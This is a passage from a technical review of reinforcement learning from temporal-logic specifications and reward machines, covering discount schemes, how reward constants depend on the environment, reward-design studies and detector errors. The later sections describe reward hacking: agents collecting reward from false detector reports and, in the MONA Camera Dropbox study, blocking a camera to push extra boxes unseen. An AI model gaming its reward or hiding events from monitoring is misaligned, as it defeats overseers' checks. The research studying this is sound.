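Other researchers kept discounted rewards but made the discount depend on the state. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses a discount factor of γ_acc in good states, γ_bad in bad states and γ everywhere else. The agent gets a reward of 1 − γ_acc for each step in a good state and nothing otherwise. Each good visit thus gives the agent a fraction of the remaining value and leaves the rest for later. If γ were 1, the rewards from n good visits would total 1 − γ_accⁿ, which is the same as the chance of ending in success under Hahn's method with ζ = γ_acc.

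Bad states need no penalty, because each visit to one reduces the value of all later rewards. With γ_acc = 0.99, γ_bad = 0.9 and no other discounting, a run that alternates forever between a good state and a bad one has a return of only about 0.09, even though it visits the good state infinitely often.

The three factors have to approach 1 at different speeds. As γ goes to 1, so must the other two, while the ratios

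(1 − γ) / (1 − γ_acc) and (1 − γ_acc) / (1 − γ_bad)

both go to 0. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that the value of a policy then tends to its probability of satisfying the condition. The two doors show why the first ratio matters:

| γ | γ_acc | First ratio | Left door | Right door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.495 |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.509 | 0.495 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
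| 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.916 | 0.500 |

In the first row, which is the original scheme with all rewards divided by 100, the agent gambles. With a ratio of 0.1, the agent chooses correctly by a small margin, but it would gamble again on a circuit of 20 steps. With a ratio of 0.01, the values are close to the true probabilities of 1 and 0.5. Lowering γ_acc instead of raising γ also reduces the ratio, but it gives too much value to a few accepting visits on the way to a dead end, as a low ζ does.

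The proof covers tasks with a single Rabin pair, in games where the environment may work against the agent. For tasks with several pairs, Bozkurt and colleagues guarantee only a lower bound on the probability of success.

Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, add a counter of visits to accepting states, up to a maximum of K. The reward for each visit can depend on the counter but never exceeds a limit U. In their experiments, the reward rises with the count so that early visits, which may lead to a dead end, bring little reward. The discount factor is 1 − r after a reward of r and γ otherwise. With K = 0, the method reduces to that of Bozkurt and colleagues (2019).

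They prove that suitable values of U and γ exist, and in a proof sketch they also suggest how to choose them:

U = 1 / C and γ = 1 − 1 / (C × N + D).

Here C is the expected number of accepting visits before a failing run settles, D is the expected number of non-accepting states before a successful run settles, and N is the expected number of steps between accepting visits after that. In one of the paper's test environments, their values give U = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. A designer who knows only the number of states and the smallest transition probability can use upper bounds for C, D and N. With 100 states and a smallest probability of 0.1, these bounds give U = 0.001 and γ of about 0.99999, so the agent must consider rewards 100,000 steps away.

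The formula for U does not always work. On the route with five accepting visits and a dead end, C is 5, so the formula allows U = 0.2. At that reward, the dead-end route is worth up to 1 − 0.8⁵, about 0.67, while the route that succeeds one time in ten is worth at most 0.1. A safe limit on the reward must also depend on the gap between the best policy and the alternatives, as Hahn and colleagues' condition does. The theorem still holds, because it claims only that suitable values exist.

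Shao and Kwiatkowska evaluated their agents by the probability of satisfying the task specification rather than by the return. They used a model checker to compute this probability exactly for each trained policy, and averaged the results over 100 runs. In a test environment where a row of accepting cells leads to a dead end, agents failed to learn the optimal policy when U was 0.5 instead of 0.1, or when γ was 0.9 instead of 0.99. Stricter values, such as U = 0.01 or γ = 0.995, did no harm. This is direct evidence that badly chosen constants cause agents to learn suboptimal policies in endless tasks, though only in a very small environment.

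Voloshin and colleagues proposed a closely related method called eventual discounting. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) describes it as discounting only steps with a positive reward, so time between visits to accepting states doesn't reduce the return. With a reward of 1 per visit and γ = 0.99, the left door is worth 100 and the right door 50. The route with five visits and a dead end is worth 4.9, less than the 10 for the route that succeeds one time in ten. With γ = 0.9, these two routes are worth 4.1 and 1, so the agent chooses the one with the dead end.

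All these methods therefore need a parameter close enough to 1, and how close depends on the environment. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, says it is unclear how to choose the key parameters of existing methods in practice.

### Which tasks rewards can express

No scheme that uses discounted rewards can do without such a parameter. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) study translations that must work without knowledge of the transition probabilities. They prove that no robust translation into discounted rewards exists even for the simplest tasks, such as reaching a goal at some point or avoiding a bad state forever.

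Suppose the goal is behind a stiff door that opens with probability e on each push, so an agent that keeps pushing is certain to reach the goal eventually. A second exit leads immediately to the goal half the time and to a dead end otherwise. With a reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, the expected discounted return from pushing is 0.503 if e is 0.01 but only 0.091 if e is 0.001. The second exit's is 0.5, so the agent pushes in the first case and takes the second exit in the other, even though the states, actions and events are the same in both. For every γ below 1, the agent will take the second exit if e is small enough.

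Long-run average rewards avoid this problem, because a finite delay doesn't change the average. But Le and colleagues describe a task that no ordinary reward function can express using long-run averages, even if the designer knows every transition probability. In their example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and then drives around for ever has the same long-run average as a car that never visits, whatever rewards the designer attaches to individual moves. A reward machine can express the task by counting the visits and giving a reward of 1 per step as long as the count is exactly one.

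Le and colleagues prove that a similar machine exists for every task that a Rabin automaton can express, and that any policy with the highest average reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the task. The machine cannot simply give a reward of 1 whenever the agent is in a region where success is still possible. If the task is to keep visiting a certain state forever, and the agent can always reach it from a neighbouring state, the agent could wait in the neighbouring state and collect the full reward without ever visiting the required one. The merchant in the earlier example collected its compliance bonus in the same way, by staying put.

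Instead, their machine selects one repeating pattern of behaviour that satisfies the task and gives a reward of 1 for every step in it. If the agent departs from the pattern, the rewards stop and can resume only after the agent discovers a transition new to it, since this may reveal a new pattern. The robot on the ten-step circuit therefore earns 1 per step, as much as the robot that makes an inspection at every step, and the left door has a value of 1, compared with 0.5 for the other door.

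To do this without knowing which transitions are possible, the machine has to record every transition it has seen, so its size is exponential. It also reads the environment's states and actions, whereas a simple reward machine reads only events. Le and colleagues cite a proof by Alur and colleagues that there is no general translation from temporal logic to simple reward machines either, even with average rewards. No method can therefore turn every formula into such a machine with constants that are right for all environments.

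*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* takes a more practical route, for tasks where nobody restarts the agent between attempts. Its translation applies to certain classes of specification, under assumptions about the structure of the environment. The example of the two doors shows why some assumption is necessary. If each accepting transition earns a reward and the agent can enter a dead end, the gamble has the higher average reward. The paper also covers agents that put the specification first and use an ordinary average reward to choose between policies that satisfy it equally well.

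### How much an agent can learn from finite experience

Even with a perfect translation, the agent has to learn the environment from experience. For discounted rewards, some algorithms have a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, which means that the policy is close to optimal with high probability after a finite number of steps that one can calculate in advance. Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee this for reaching a goal or avoiding a bad state if the transition probabilities are completely unknown. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026), Yang, Littman and Carbin showed the same for temporal logic in general in 2022.

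Very rare events can determine whether an infinite run succeeds. Suppose an agent has to stay in one of two corridors forever without meeting C. C never appears in the first corridor, but appears in the second with a probability of one in a billion per step. If the agent stays in the second corridor, it is certain to meet C eventually. Yet after a million steps in each corridor, there is a 99.9% chance that it hasn't seen C. With a discount factor of 0.99, the difference between the corridors would hardly matter, because almost all of the return comes from the first thousand steps.

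Extra knowledge can restore the guarantee. If the agent knows that no possible event has a probability below one in a thousand, about 4,600 steps without meeting C are enough to call a corridor safe with 99% confidence. Palasamudram and colleagues list other quantities that would also work, such as how quickly the process settles into its long-run behaviour, but an agent in a new environment usually knows none of these quantities.

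An algorithm can still learn the right policy in the limit. Le and colleagues solve a sequence of discounted problems, with a discount factor of 1 − 1/k in round k and a shrinking margin of error. They prove that from some round onwards nearly every learned policy is optimal, and that with probability 1 the errors eventually stop. The result settled an open question for temporal logic, but they ran no experiments.

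Palasamudram and colleagues reach a similar result without using rewards. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and computes the chance of reaching the goal directly. In round k it assumes that the smallest transition probability is 1/2ᵏ, and it halves the permitted error and risk of failure each round. Eventually the assumption is true and the permitted error is smaller than the gap between the best policy and the next best. From then on, with probability 1, only finitely many rounds can fail. A 2025 algorithm by Majumdar and colleagues gives a weaker guarantee, which allows the agent to return to non-optimal policies infinitely often.

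Without reward constants, the agent has no incentive to visit some accepting states more often than others. Palasamudram and colleagues found that optimal policies emerged quickly on standard benchmarks. But the round after which the policy stays optimal depends on the smallest transition probability and the gap between policies, so a designer watching the algorithm run can't tell whether it has reached that round.

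## Why no constant is right in every environment

For a task that ends, the machine can give a single reward at the finish, but designers often add rewards for intermediate stages, penalties for broken rules and a small penalty per step to make the agent finish sooner. Even if no loop has a positive lap reward, the agent can do badly because one of these values is too small or too large relative to the others. The right size for each depends on distances and probabilities in the environment, which the automaton does not contain.

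### Stopping at partial progress

Suppose the office agent has picked up the coffee and collected its reward for that. The delivery takes n steps. Each step of walking costs c, and standing still costs nothing. At the end, the agent either delivers the coffee, with probability q and a reward of b, or spills it, with a penalty of l. It does better to stand still with the cup if

γⁿ⁻¹(qb − (1 − q)l) < c(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹).

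With γ = 0.95, b = 5, l = 2, c = 0.1 and q = 0.9, the agent delivers the coffee if the office is 10 steps away, because the left side is 2.71 and the right side is 0.80. At 30 steps, the two sides are 0.97 and 1.57, so the agent stays where it is. It stops delivering once the office is 24 steps away. If c were 0, delay alone would not stop it from delivering, because a discounted reward is still positive. The risk of a spill also matters. At 10 steps, the agent stays where it is if it would spill the coffee more than about 53% of the time.

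The robot-arm agents of Castanyer and colleagues, which grasped an object without moving it, may have had this problem, but the initial reward values are not given. The agents were trained on five simulated tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, such as fitting a nut on a peg and putting a puck on a shelf. In the final version, bringing the object near the goal gives a reward of 0.8 and letting go of it gives −0.4. Ignoring later rewards, an agent holding the object gains on average by moving it if its chance of keeping hold is above 1/3. If moving it gave only 0.2, that chance would have to be above 2/3, which is high for an agent early in training. Averaged over three runs, agents trained with the final values succeeded more often in most of the tasks than agents rewarded only for success.

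People intervened in three of the seven groups of environments that the paper lists. Two were the dropped key and the robot arm. The third was a corridor task, where the draft rewarded too few events and a person advised the model to add intermediate rewards. Nobody intervened in 1,000 machines generated for small grid tasks, but another language model judged whether those machines were correct.

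One of the printed machines still has a fault of this kind. After the agent opens the second of two doors, entering the goal room earns 0.3 and picking up a ball earns 1, and both events lead to the same final state. If the ball is inside the room, the agent has to enter first, and the machine then gives no reward for picking up the ball. The agents still solved the task because they also received the environment's reward for finishing it.

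### Paying the price of a violation

Now suppose that a rule forbids stepping on a wet floor, with a penalty of p. The permitted route to a reward of R takes n steps. A short cut saves k of them, but with probability x it puts the agent on the wet floor at step j. The agent takes the short cut if

xp < Rγⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻ʲ(1 − γᵏ).

If γ = 0.95, R = 10, the permitted route takes 20 steps, and the short cut takes 12 and crosses the wet floor at step 6, then the right side is 2.47. A penalty of 2.5 is therefore enough if the short cut always crosses the wet floor. In a larger building where the permitted route takes 42 steps, the penalty has to exceed 5.77. The penalty never has to exceed R, however long the permitted route is, so a penalty of 10 deters any violation that is certain to occur, in any building.

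That ceiling disappears when the violation is only a risk. If the short cut leads to the wet floor one time in a hundred, the penalty has to be above 247. Suppose the designer sets it to 250 and then moves the agent to a building with a single route, 12 steps long, with a 5% risk at step 6. The delivery is now worth 5.69 and the expected penalty is 9.67, so the agent never sets out, although it would have made a clean delivery 95% of the time. The method that computed penalties for the merchant avoids such mistakes only because it uses the map of the environment the agent is in.

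### Ending the episode early

In the original office machine, breaking a decoration ends the episode with a reward of 0. Suppose a designer adds a cost of c for every step. If the office is n steps away and the nearest decoration m steps away, the agent does better to break the decoration if

Rγⁿ⁻¹ < c(γᵐ + γᵐ⁺¹ + … + γⁿ⁻¹).

The right side is the step cost the agent saves by finishing sooner. With γ = 0.95, R = 10, c = 0.5 and a decoration two steps away, the agent delivers the coffee if the office is at most 16 steps away and breaks the decoration if the office is farther.

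A penalty for breaking decorations helps. Even an agent that walks forever loses only c / (1 − γ) = 10 in discounted reward, so a penalty above 9.5 makes deliberate breakage a bad choice in every building. But if the agent sometimes breaks a decoration by accident, the designer again has to balance the penalty against the risk.

### A slip that no penalty can correct

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) argue in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* that this dependence on the environment is a general weakness of rewards. They compare a reward function to a program and the environment to its input, and want a program that works for every input.

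In one example, an agent should reach a goal without touching a bad state, and it has two actions. The direct action passes through a bad state for one step and then reaches the goal. The risky action reaches the goal without touching a bad state with probability 1 − p, but with probability p it leaves the agent in another bad state forever. The direct action never completes the task, so the risky one is better for every p below 1.

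Let the goal be worth 1, each step in a bad state −r, and γ = 0.8. Counting from the step after the choice, the values are

direct: −r + 0.8

risky: 0.8(1 − p) − pr / (1 − 0.8) = 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr.

The risky action has the higher value if r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. The penalty this requires rises steeply with p:

| Chance of slipping, p | Penalty r must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 |
| 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.15 | 0.48 |
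| 0.19 | 3.04 |
| 0.20 or more | no penalty works |

Littman and colleagues give the cases p = 0.1 and p = 0.3. At 0.3, the only values of r that work are below −0.48, which would reward the agent for entering bad states. The general limit is p = 1 − γ, so with γ = 0.9 every penalty already fails at p = 0.1. The task depends only on whether the agent visits a bad state at all, but the return adds up discounted visits, so a small chance of endless visits can outweigh one certain visit.

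A reward machine can remember whether the agent has visited a bad state. If the first such visit moves the machine to a terminal state with reward 0, and arriving without one earns 1, the direct action is worth 0 and the risky one 0.8(1 − p), so the agent chooses correctly for every p below 1. Littman and colleagues fix the problem the same way, by adding this one bit of memory. The example therefore shows a problem with constants attached to environment states, which a well-built automaton avoids.

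### Operators that expire

The proposed language, geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), builds in this memory and replaces the discount factor with a fixed probability e that each temporal operator expires at each step. "Eventually p" means that p must happen before the operator expires, and "always q" means that q must hold until then. Software translates the formula into an automaton with random transitions and combines it with the environment. The agent receives a reward of 1 in the accepting state and 0 elsewhere, so its return is the probability of satisfying the formula.

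Expiry makes tasks such as "always stay in a good state" learnable. Under ordinary temporal logic, no finite amount of experience is enough to distinguish a perfectly safe choice from one with a tiny risk per step, as with the two corridors. With expiry, a small error in estimating the environment causes only a small error in the result. For example, when e = 0.1, the chance of success is 1 for an agent that never leaves the good state, 0.99 for one that leaves with probability 0.001 per step, and 0.91 if that probability is 0.01.

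In exchange, the designer gives up the original meaning of the formula. At e = 0.1, "always" covers ten steps on average. Littman and colleagues note that agents also prefer to finish quickly, so their behavior again depends on distance. In the slippery office from the beginning, the operator can expire on every step before arrival, which has the same effect as a discount factor of 1 − e. The agent therefore still takes the short, risky route at e = 0.1. It takes the safe detour only if e is below about 0.015, and a longer detour would require a smaller e. The new language removes the penalty, but the designer still has to fit one constant to the environment. This is consistent with the proof by Alur and colleagues that no translation into discounted rewards works in every environment.

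A formula can also mean something its author did not intend. In one demonstration, the agent has to avoid blue cells until it reaches a red one and then go to a green one. It walks around a blue barrier to reach red, then straight through the barrier to reach green, because the ban ended when it reached red. Littman and colleagues intended this, but a designer who wanted the agent to avoid blue throughout would have needed "always" instead of "until". The demonstrations are small, with grids of 25 cells that become decision processes with 98 states.

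### How people choose the numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, design rewards for a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gets thirsty with probability 0.1 per step and can eat only when it is not thirsty. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step, and its task is to be free of hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible.

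Participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and the available algorithms could learn from it, yet 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties. The best policy for a participant's chosen rewards did the task properly in 83% of cases when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but in only 47% when they were in opposite corners.

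One participant set the reward to −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it was only one of them, and 1 when it was neither. A rough calculation without discounting shows why this worked in one layout and failed in the other. An agent that stays at the water and drinks whenever it gets thirsty averages about 0.45 per step. An agent that walks to the food, eats, and goes back for water as soon as it is thirsty averages about 0.62 if the food is 3 steps away but only 0.38 if it is 9 steps away. As in the coffee example, whether the agent does its task depends on the distance.

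Booth and colleagues trace such errors to how participants reasoned. Of the 30, 83% chose numbers by ranking how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Being hungry with plenty of water is better than being hungry and thirsty, but a positive number for it rewards the agent for staying there.

The learning algorithm and its settings also matter. Of 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 had tried but not submitted another that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment with 5,196 reward functions, the rankings by performance during training at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated (rank correlation 0.07). These results all come from one toy task, though a task this simple should have been easier than most.

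A study of non-experts is more favourable to rewards. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed 15 people videos of simple robot tasks and asked them to specify each behaviour, once as a goal and once as a table of rewards. The rewards were correct in 47% of cases and the goals in only 18%. Many participants had included conditions in their goals that held only midway, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. When five other people saw new videos that showed which facts became false, 67% of the rewards and 73% of the goals were correct. Participants still found goals easier and spent much less time on them. The tasks had no random outcomes and no way to get stuck in a loop, so the study did not test most of what makes the size of a reward hard to choose.

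### Checking what the constants imply

Before training anything, a designer can work out which trade-offs a set of constants implies. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks for reward functions, two of which deal directly with trade-offs, and applies them to 19 publications on self-driving cars.

One way to test a reward function is to compare its returns for two runs that everybody would rank the same way. Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. If a complete trip earns 10 for progress and a crash subtracts 3, the crashing car earns 5 − 3 = 2 and the parked car earns 0. Of nine published reward functions for which they could calculate the returns, seven gave the crashing car the higher return.

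The other check finds the risk at which the reward function is indifferent between driving and staying parked. Write G for the return of a run without discounting, and s for the probability of a successful trip at which

G(parked) = s × G(success) + (1 − s) × G(crash).

Let s be the success rate at which driving is worth the same as parking. If crashes happen halfway through a trip, a car with that success rate drives (s / (1 − s) + 0.5) × trip length per collision. Suppose parking is worth 0, success 10 and a crash −90. Then s is 0.9, and the designer has accepted one collision every 95 km on 10 km trips, but one every 9.5 km on 1 km trips. To require a million kilometres per collision on the longer trips, the designer would need a crash penalty of about a million.

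None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive as safely as a drunk American aged 16 or 17, based on a rough estimate of how often such drivers crash. Even the strictest one would allow a car to crash 2,000 times as often. This standard does not apply to one of the nine, which was for a racing game, but it does apply to the other eight.

Designers have a reason to keep the penalty low. If it is large, an agent that still drives badly may correctly learn that staying still is better than driving, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. The low penalty is then a temporary aid to learning and not part of the task definition.

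These checks depend on someone thinking of the right runs to compare. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a program that searches for environments in which the current reward may lead to bad behaviour, so that the designer can revise it. With simulated designers, this worked better than picking environments at random or picking ones that looked difficult. In one of the useful environments, the agent crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars, which was easy by the usual measures. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a score for how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between sets of possible runs, but warns that the score can be misleading if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person believes.

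### What constants can express

The case against constants depends on treating the task as pass or fail. In Littman and colleagues' example, the specification favours the risky action for every p below 1. At p = 0.99, the agent accepts a 99% chance of being stuck in a bad state for ever to avoid touching one for a single step. If the bad state is a scuffed wall, most people would rather take the direct route and accept the scuff. A penalty that makes the agent do the same may express what the designer wants.

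A pass-or-fail specification can also make a self-driving car take too much risk, whereas the strict ranking keeps it in the garage. A car told to maximise its chance of arriving without a collision will set out in a storm even if it will probably crash, because it has no chance of arriving if it stays parked. A ratio of two constants lets the designer set the acceptable risk between these extremes.

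Knox and colleagues suggest expressing everything in money, so that the numbers have a common meaning. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At that value, a trip worth $20 to the passenger justifies at most a one in 580,000 risk of death, ignoring all other costs. That number comes from outside the environment and doesn't change with the length of the road. Littman and colleagues likewise regard rewards as most useful when every outcome has a value in one unit, such as time, money or energy, but they doubt that anyone can put a meaningful price on a scuffed wall or a dropped fork.

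A graded reward can fail to rank outcomes correctly even when its unit is clear. Knox and colleagues consider a reward proportional to the distance covered. It gives the same average to a taxi that always drops its passenger halfway and to one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. They would prefer the second taxi. Rewarding only arrival would rank the taxis correctly, but it would give nothing for a drop-off one street from the destination.

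*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) keeps the constants but changes how the agent interprets them. Designers check their rewards in the situations they have in mind, so the agent treats the written reward as evidence of what they wanted in those situations. It infers which objectives would have led them to choose those constants, and acts cautiously in new environments where these objectives conflict.

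## When the event detector can be fooled

Suppose the automaton is correct and the designer has found the right constants. The machine still gives reward for the events that the labelling function reports, whether or not they happened. An agent can therefore earn reward by causing false reports, as the hallucinating NetHack agent did, or avoid a penalty by preventing true ones. (Outsiders can also corrupt the labels to mislead an agent, which researchers have studied separately.)

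### Random errors and errors an agent can seek out

Some detector errors do little harm. Suppose a one-state machine gives a reward of c for each report of an event. The detector reports the event with probability t on steps where it happens and probability f on steps where it doesn't, so the expected reward is ct for a step with the event and cf for a step without it. If t and f are the same everywhere and t is larger than f, the errors only add cf to the expected reward for every step and lower the extra reward for a real event from c to c(t − f). When all runs have the same length, the best policy stays the same. Training averages over the errors, although it needs more data.

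Errors that depend on where the agent is do not average out. Suppose a poster of a coffee cup makes the detector report coffee on 90% of the steps the agent spends in front of it. An agent that stays there earns 0.9c per step, while one that fetches real coffee every ten steps earns 0.1c. The agent can learn to stay there just by coming across the poster while exploring, without understanding the error.

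In a machine with memory, even random errors can change the best policy, because a single false report can move the machine to a later state, where it can remain. The office machine enters u₁ on the first report of coffee and stays there until the delivery. If the detector falsely reports coffee on 1% of steps, the machine has a 63% chance of entering u₁ within 100 steps, even if the agent never goes near the coffee.

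Suppose the agent starts one step from the office and ten steps from the coffee station, γ is 0.95, and the detector never misses real coffee. The agent can wait outside the office until the machine enters u₁. Or it can set out for the coffee and turn back at the first report, true or false. The returns are:

| False reports | Wait outside the office | Set out for the coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of steps | 0.16 | 0.38 |
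| 10% of steps | 0.66 | 0.55 |

At the higher error rate, waiting is better, and the agent earns its reward without ever fetching coffee.

### Blocking the camera

The clearest case of an agent deliberately hiding a true event comes from a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) used it to test a training method against multi-step reward hacking. The grid, usually 4 × 4, has two boxes and a hole in the bottom-left corner, and the agent's job is to push one box into the hole. A camera looks along the bottom row and ends the episode when it sees a box go in.

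The agent earns 1 for every box that enters the hole, whether or not the camera sees it, and loses 0.01 per step. Episodes last at most 50 steps. If the agent first pushes a box into the camera's line of sight, it can push the other box into the hole without ending the episode, and then push in the first one as well. Leaving out the step penalty, the machine that the designer assumed and the one that the agent faces are:

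| Event in u₀ | Assumed machine | Actual machine |
|---|---|---|
| box enters the hole in view of the camera | reward 1, terminal | reward 1, terminal |
| box enters the hole while the view is blocked | (not considered) | reward 1, back to u₀ |
| no box enters the hole | reward 0, stay in u₀ | reward 0, stay in u₀ |

A search of the assumed machine's transitions would find nothing wrong because that machine has no rewarded loop. But the actual machine has a loop with a lap reward of 1, which the agent can repeat until it runs out of boxes.

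If pushing in one box takes 5 steps and the longer plan takes 15, the returns are 0.95 and 1.85. Pushing in the second box raises the return whenever the agent has time for it, because it adds 1 and the step penalties in a whole episode total at most 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues also define an ideal reward, which the agent doesn't see. It gives 1 for the first box and −1 for each further one, so the longer plan has an ideal return of −0.15.

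The agents' policies came from value iteration, which works backwards from the end of an episode, and the agents differed in how many steps ahead they planned. Those that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera. Poor learning cannot explain this behaviour, because value iteration calculated the policies exactly. But the environment was built to allow this trick, so the result can't show how often such opportunities arise by accident.

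The method under test, MONA, makes the agent consider only the next step's reward and an approval score for how useful the step seems for the rest of the task. The score came from the policy that is best for the ideal reward, and the agent pushed in one box as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the score, agents had to plan further ahead to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some planning horizon gave good performance without blocking. However, the test assumed that someone had already solved the task correctly, since the score came from that solution.

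In this environment, a better automaton would have prevented the trick, whether one calls it gaming or tampering. The reward program registers every box, so the automaton could move to a second state after the first box and give no reward for later ones. The step penalty would then give the agent a reason to keep the camera's view clear, since that would end the episode sooner.

### Agents that misjudge their own progress

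Detector errors can also affect an agent whose rewards are correct. In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained agents on rewards computed from the true events. The agents could not see those events, so they had to estimate the machine state from uncertain information. A later version of the paper, *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024), extended the theory and experiments.

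In their running example, a robot earns 1 for digging up gold and taking it to a depot. It can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, and has only an estimated probability of gold for each cell. Two simple ways of tracking the machine state fail:

- **Thresholding** assumes that an event happened if its probability is at least 50%. One pyrite cell has an estimated probability of 0.6, so the robot digs there, treats the gold as found and goes to the depot with nothing.
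- **Independent belief updating** keeps a belief, which is a probability for each machine state, but treats every dig as new evidence. After k digs in a cell rated 0.3, the estimated chance of having gold is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, or 0.83 after five digs. The chance should stay at 0.3, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does. The robot kept digging in the same place.

The same weaknesses appeared in tasks with image observations. In one, a vehicle with only a forward-facing camera has to collect a package and return home without crossing a red light. With thresholding, it reversed through the junction. It couldn't see the light, and because red was less likely than not, its estimate of the machine state recorded no violation. In another task, a robot has to make sure three kitchen chores are done. Each is already done with probability 1/3, and the robot can't check from outside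 the kitchen. After ten steps outside, independent updating gives a probability of about 95% that all three are done, when the true probability is 1 in 27. The robot wandered around outside and never did the chores.

These agents did badly even by their own reward. Li and colleagues estimate a 36% chance of red at a blind crossing. The vehicle gets 1 for returning home with the package, or −1 if it has crossed on red, so one blind crossing lowers the expected reward for returning from 1 to 0.28. Under the earlier test, this is poor learning, not reward hacking. It probably happens because the vehicle receives the penalty only at home, when the estimated machine state is the same whether it crossed blindly or safely.

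Their remedy is to predict the machine state directly. A recurrent neural network, which takes past observations into account, learns from examples labelled with the true machine state and outputs a belief about that state for the policy to use. The network can learn that repeated digs in one cell are linked, since digging again doesn't change the true machine state in its examples. In all four environments of the 2024 experiments, agents using this method performed about as well as agents that knew the true events, averaged over eight runs.

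Li and colleagues also prove that a network of this kind can give the correct belief even when the agent can't observe the whole environment. The two simpler methods can fail in that setting even with the best possible detector. However, training the network requires the true machine states for every new task, and it may work badly for transitions that are rare in the training examples.

### Machines that run on a model's reports

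If the same uncertain reports also determine the reward, a mistaken belief can earn reward. Parac, Ardon and colleagues face this problem in RM-VLM, which uses a vision-language model, a model that can answer questions about images, as the labelling function. The method has three steps:

1. On a set of recorded runs, compare the model's reports with the true events to estimate how often it detects each event correctly and how often it reports the event falsely.
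2. After each new image, update the belief over machine states. A transition gets more weight if its event was likely to happen in that machine state and would explain the report.
3. Give the agent the change in the expected total of the machine's rewards under this belief.

Over a run, these changes add up to the final expected total. Without discounting, an agent therefore can't gain extra reward by repeatedly making the belief rise and fall, because it loses on each fall what it gained on the rise.

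A constructed example shows how much protection the belief gives. A machine moves from u₀ to u₁ on one event, with a reward of 1. The event has a 5% chance per step in either state, and the detector reports it 90% of the time when it happens and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The first report raises the probability of u₁ from 0 to

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32,

so a single false alarm earns 0.32 instead of 1. But the update treats errors in successive images as independent, as the robot did with its digs. After ten false reports in a row, the belief in u₁ is 0.98 and the agent has collected almost the full reward. An agent that found an object that fools the model could earn this by continuing to look at it.

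RM-VLM has some protection against this. Its machines include physical preconditions, so a false report of an open drawer has no effect if the drawer must first be unlocked. It also uses knowledge of which events occur together. For example, an object with a shape must also have a colour. Parac, Ardon and colleagues report that RM-VLM achieved higher task success than earlier reward methods based on vision-language models in all three of their test domains. This suggests that detector errors didn't ruin performance, though it doesn't rule out exploitation in individual runs.

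A detector's measured accuracy is hard to interpret once an agent trains on its reports. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o, without extra training, as the detector for the traffic-light task. The resulting beliefs gave the true machine state nearly as much probability as beliefs based on a detector trained on correct labels for that task. But the 100 test runs came from an agent acting at random, which doesn't seek out errors. Suppose a detector is wrong in 1% of the images from such runs, always because of the same object. If a trained agent stays next to that object, the detector will be wrong in nearly every image. In two of their environments, Li and colleagues therefore kept training their own detectors on data from the learning agent, which requires a continuing supply of true labels.

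Detector errors can also get into the automaton itself if software learns it from reported events. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) uses a logic-based program that favours small machines but penalises them for each recorded run they fail to explain. The program gives priority to runs with more certain labels, and it learns a new machine when the agent produces a run that seems to contradict the current one. It also handles continuous states, unlike an earlier version, *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024), which handled only discrete ones.

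Agents trained this way performed about as well as those with handcrafted machines, and better than agents that used only a recurrent network. In the formal setting of Parac, Nodari and colleagues, the environment also gives the agent a signal showing whether it has reached the goal. This is a strong safeguard because the learning program can use these outcomes to reject a machine that treats a false event as success.

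### What a better automaton can prevent

A simple reward machine gives the same rewards to any two runs with the same sequence of reported events. If a fake delivery and a real one produce the same reports, no change to the machine's states or reward constants can make it reward them differently. If the reports differ at any step, an automaton may be able to distinguish the two.

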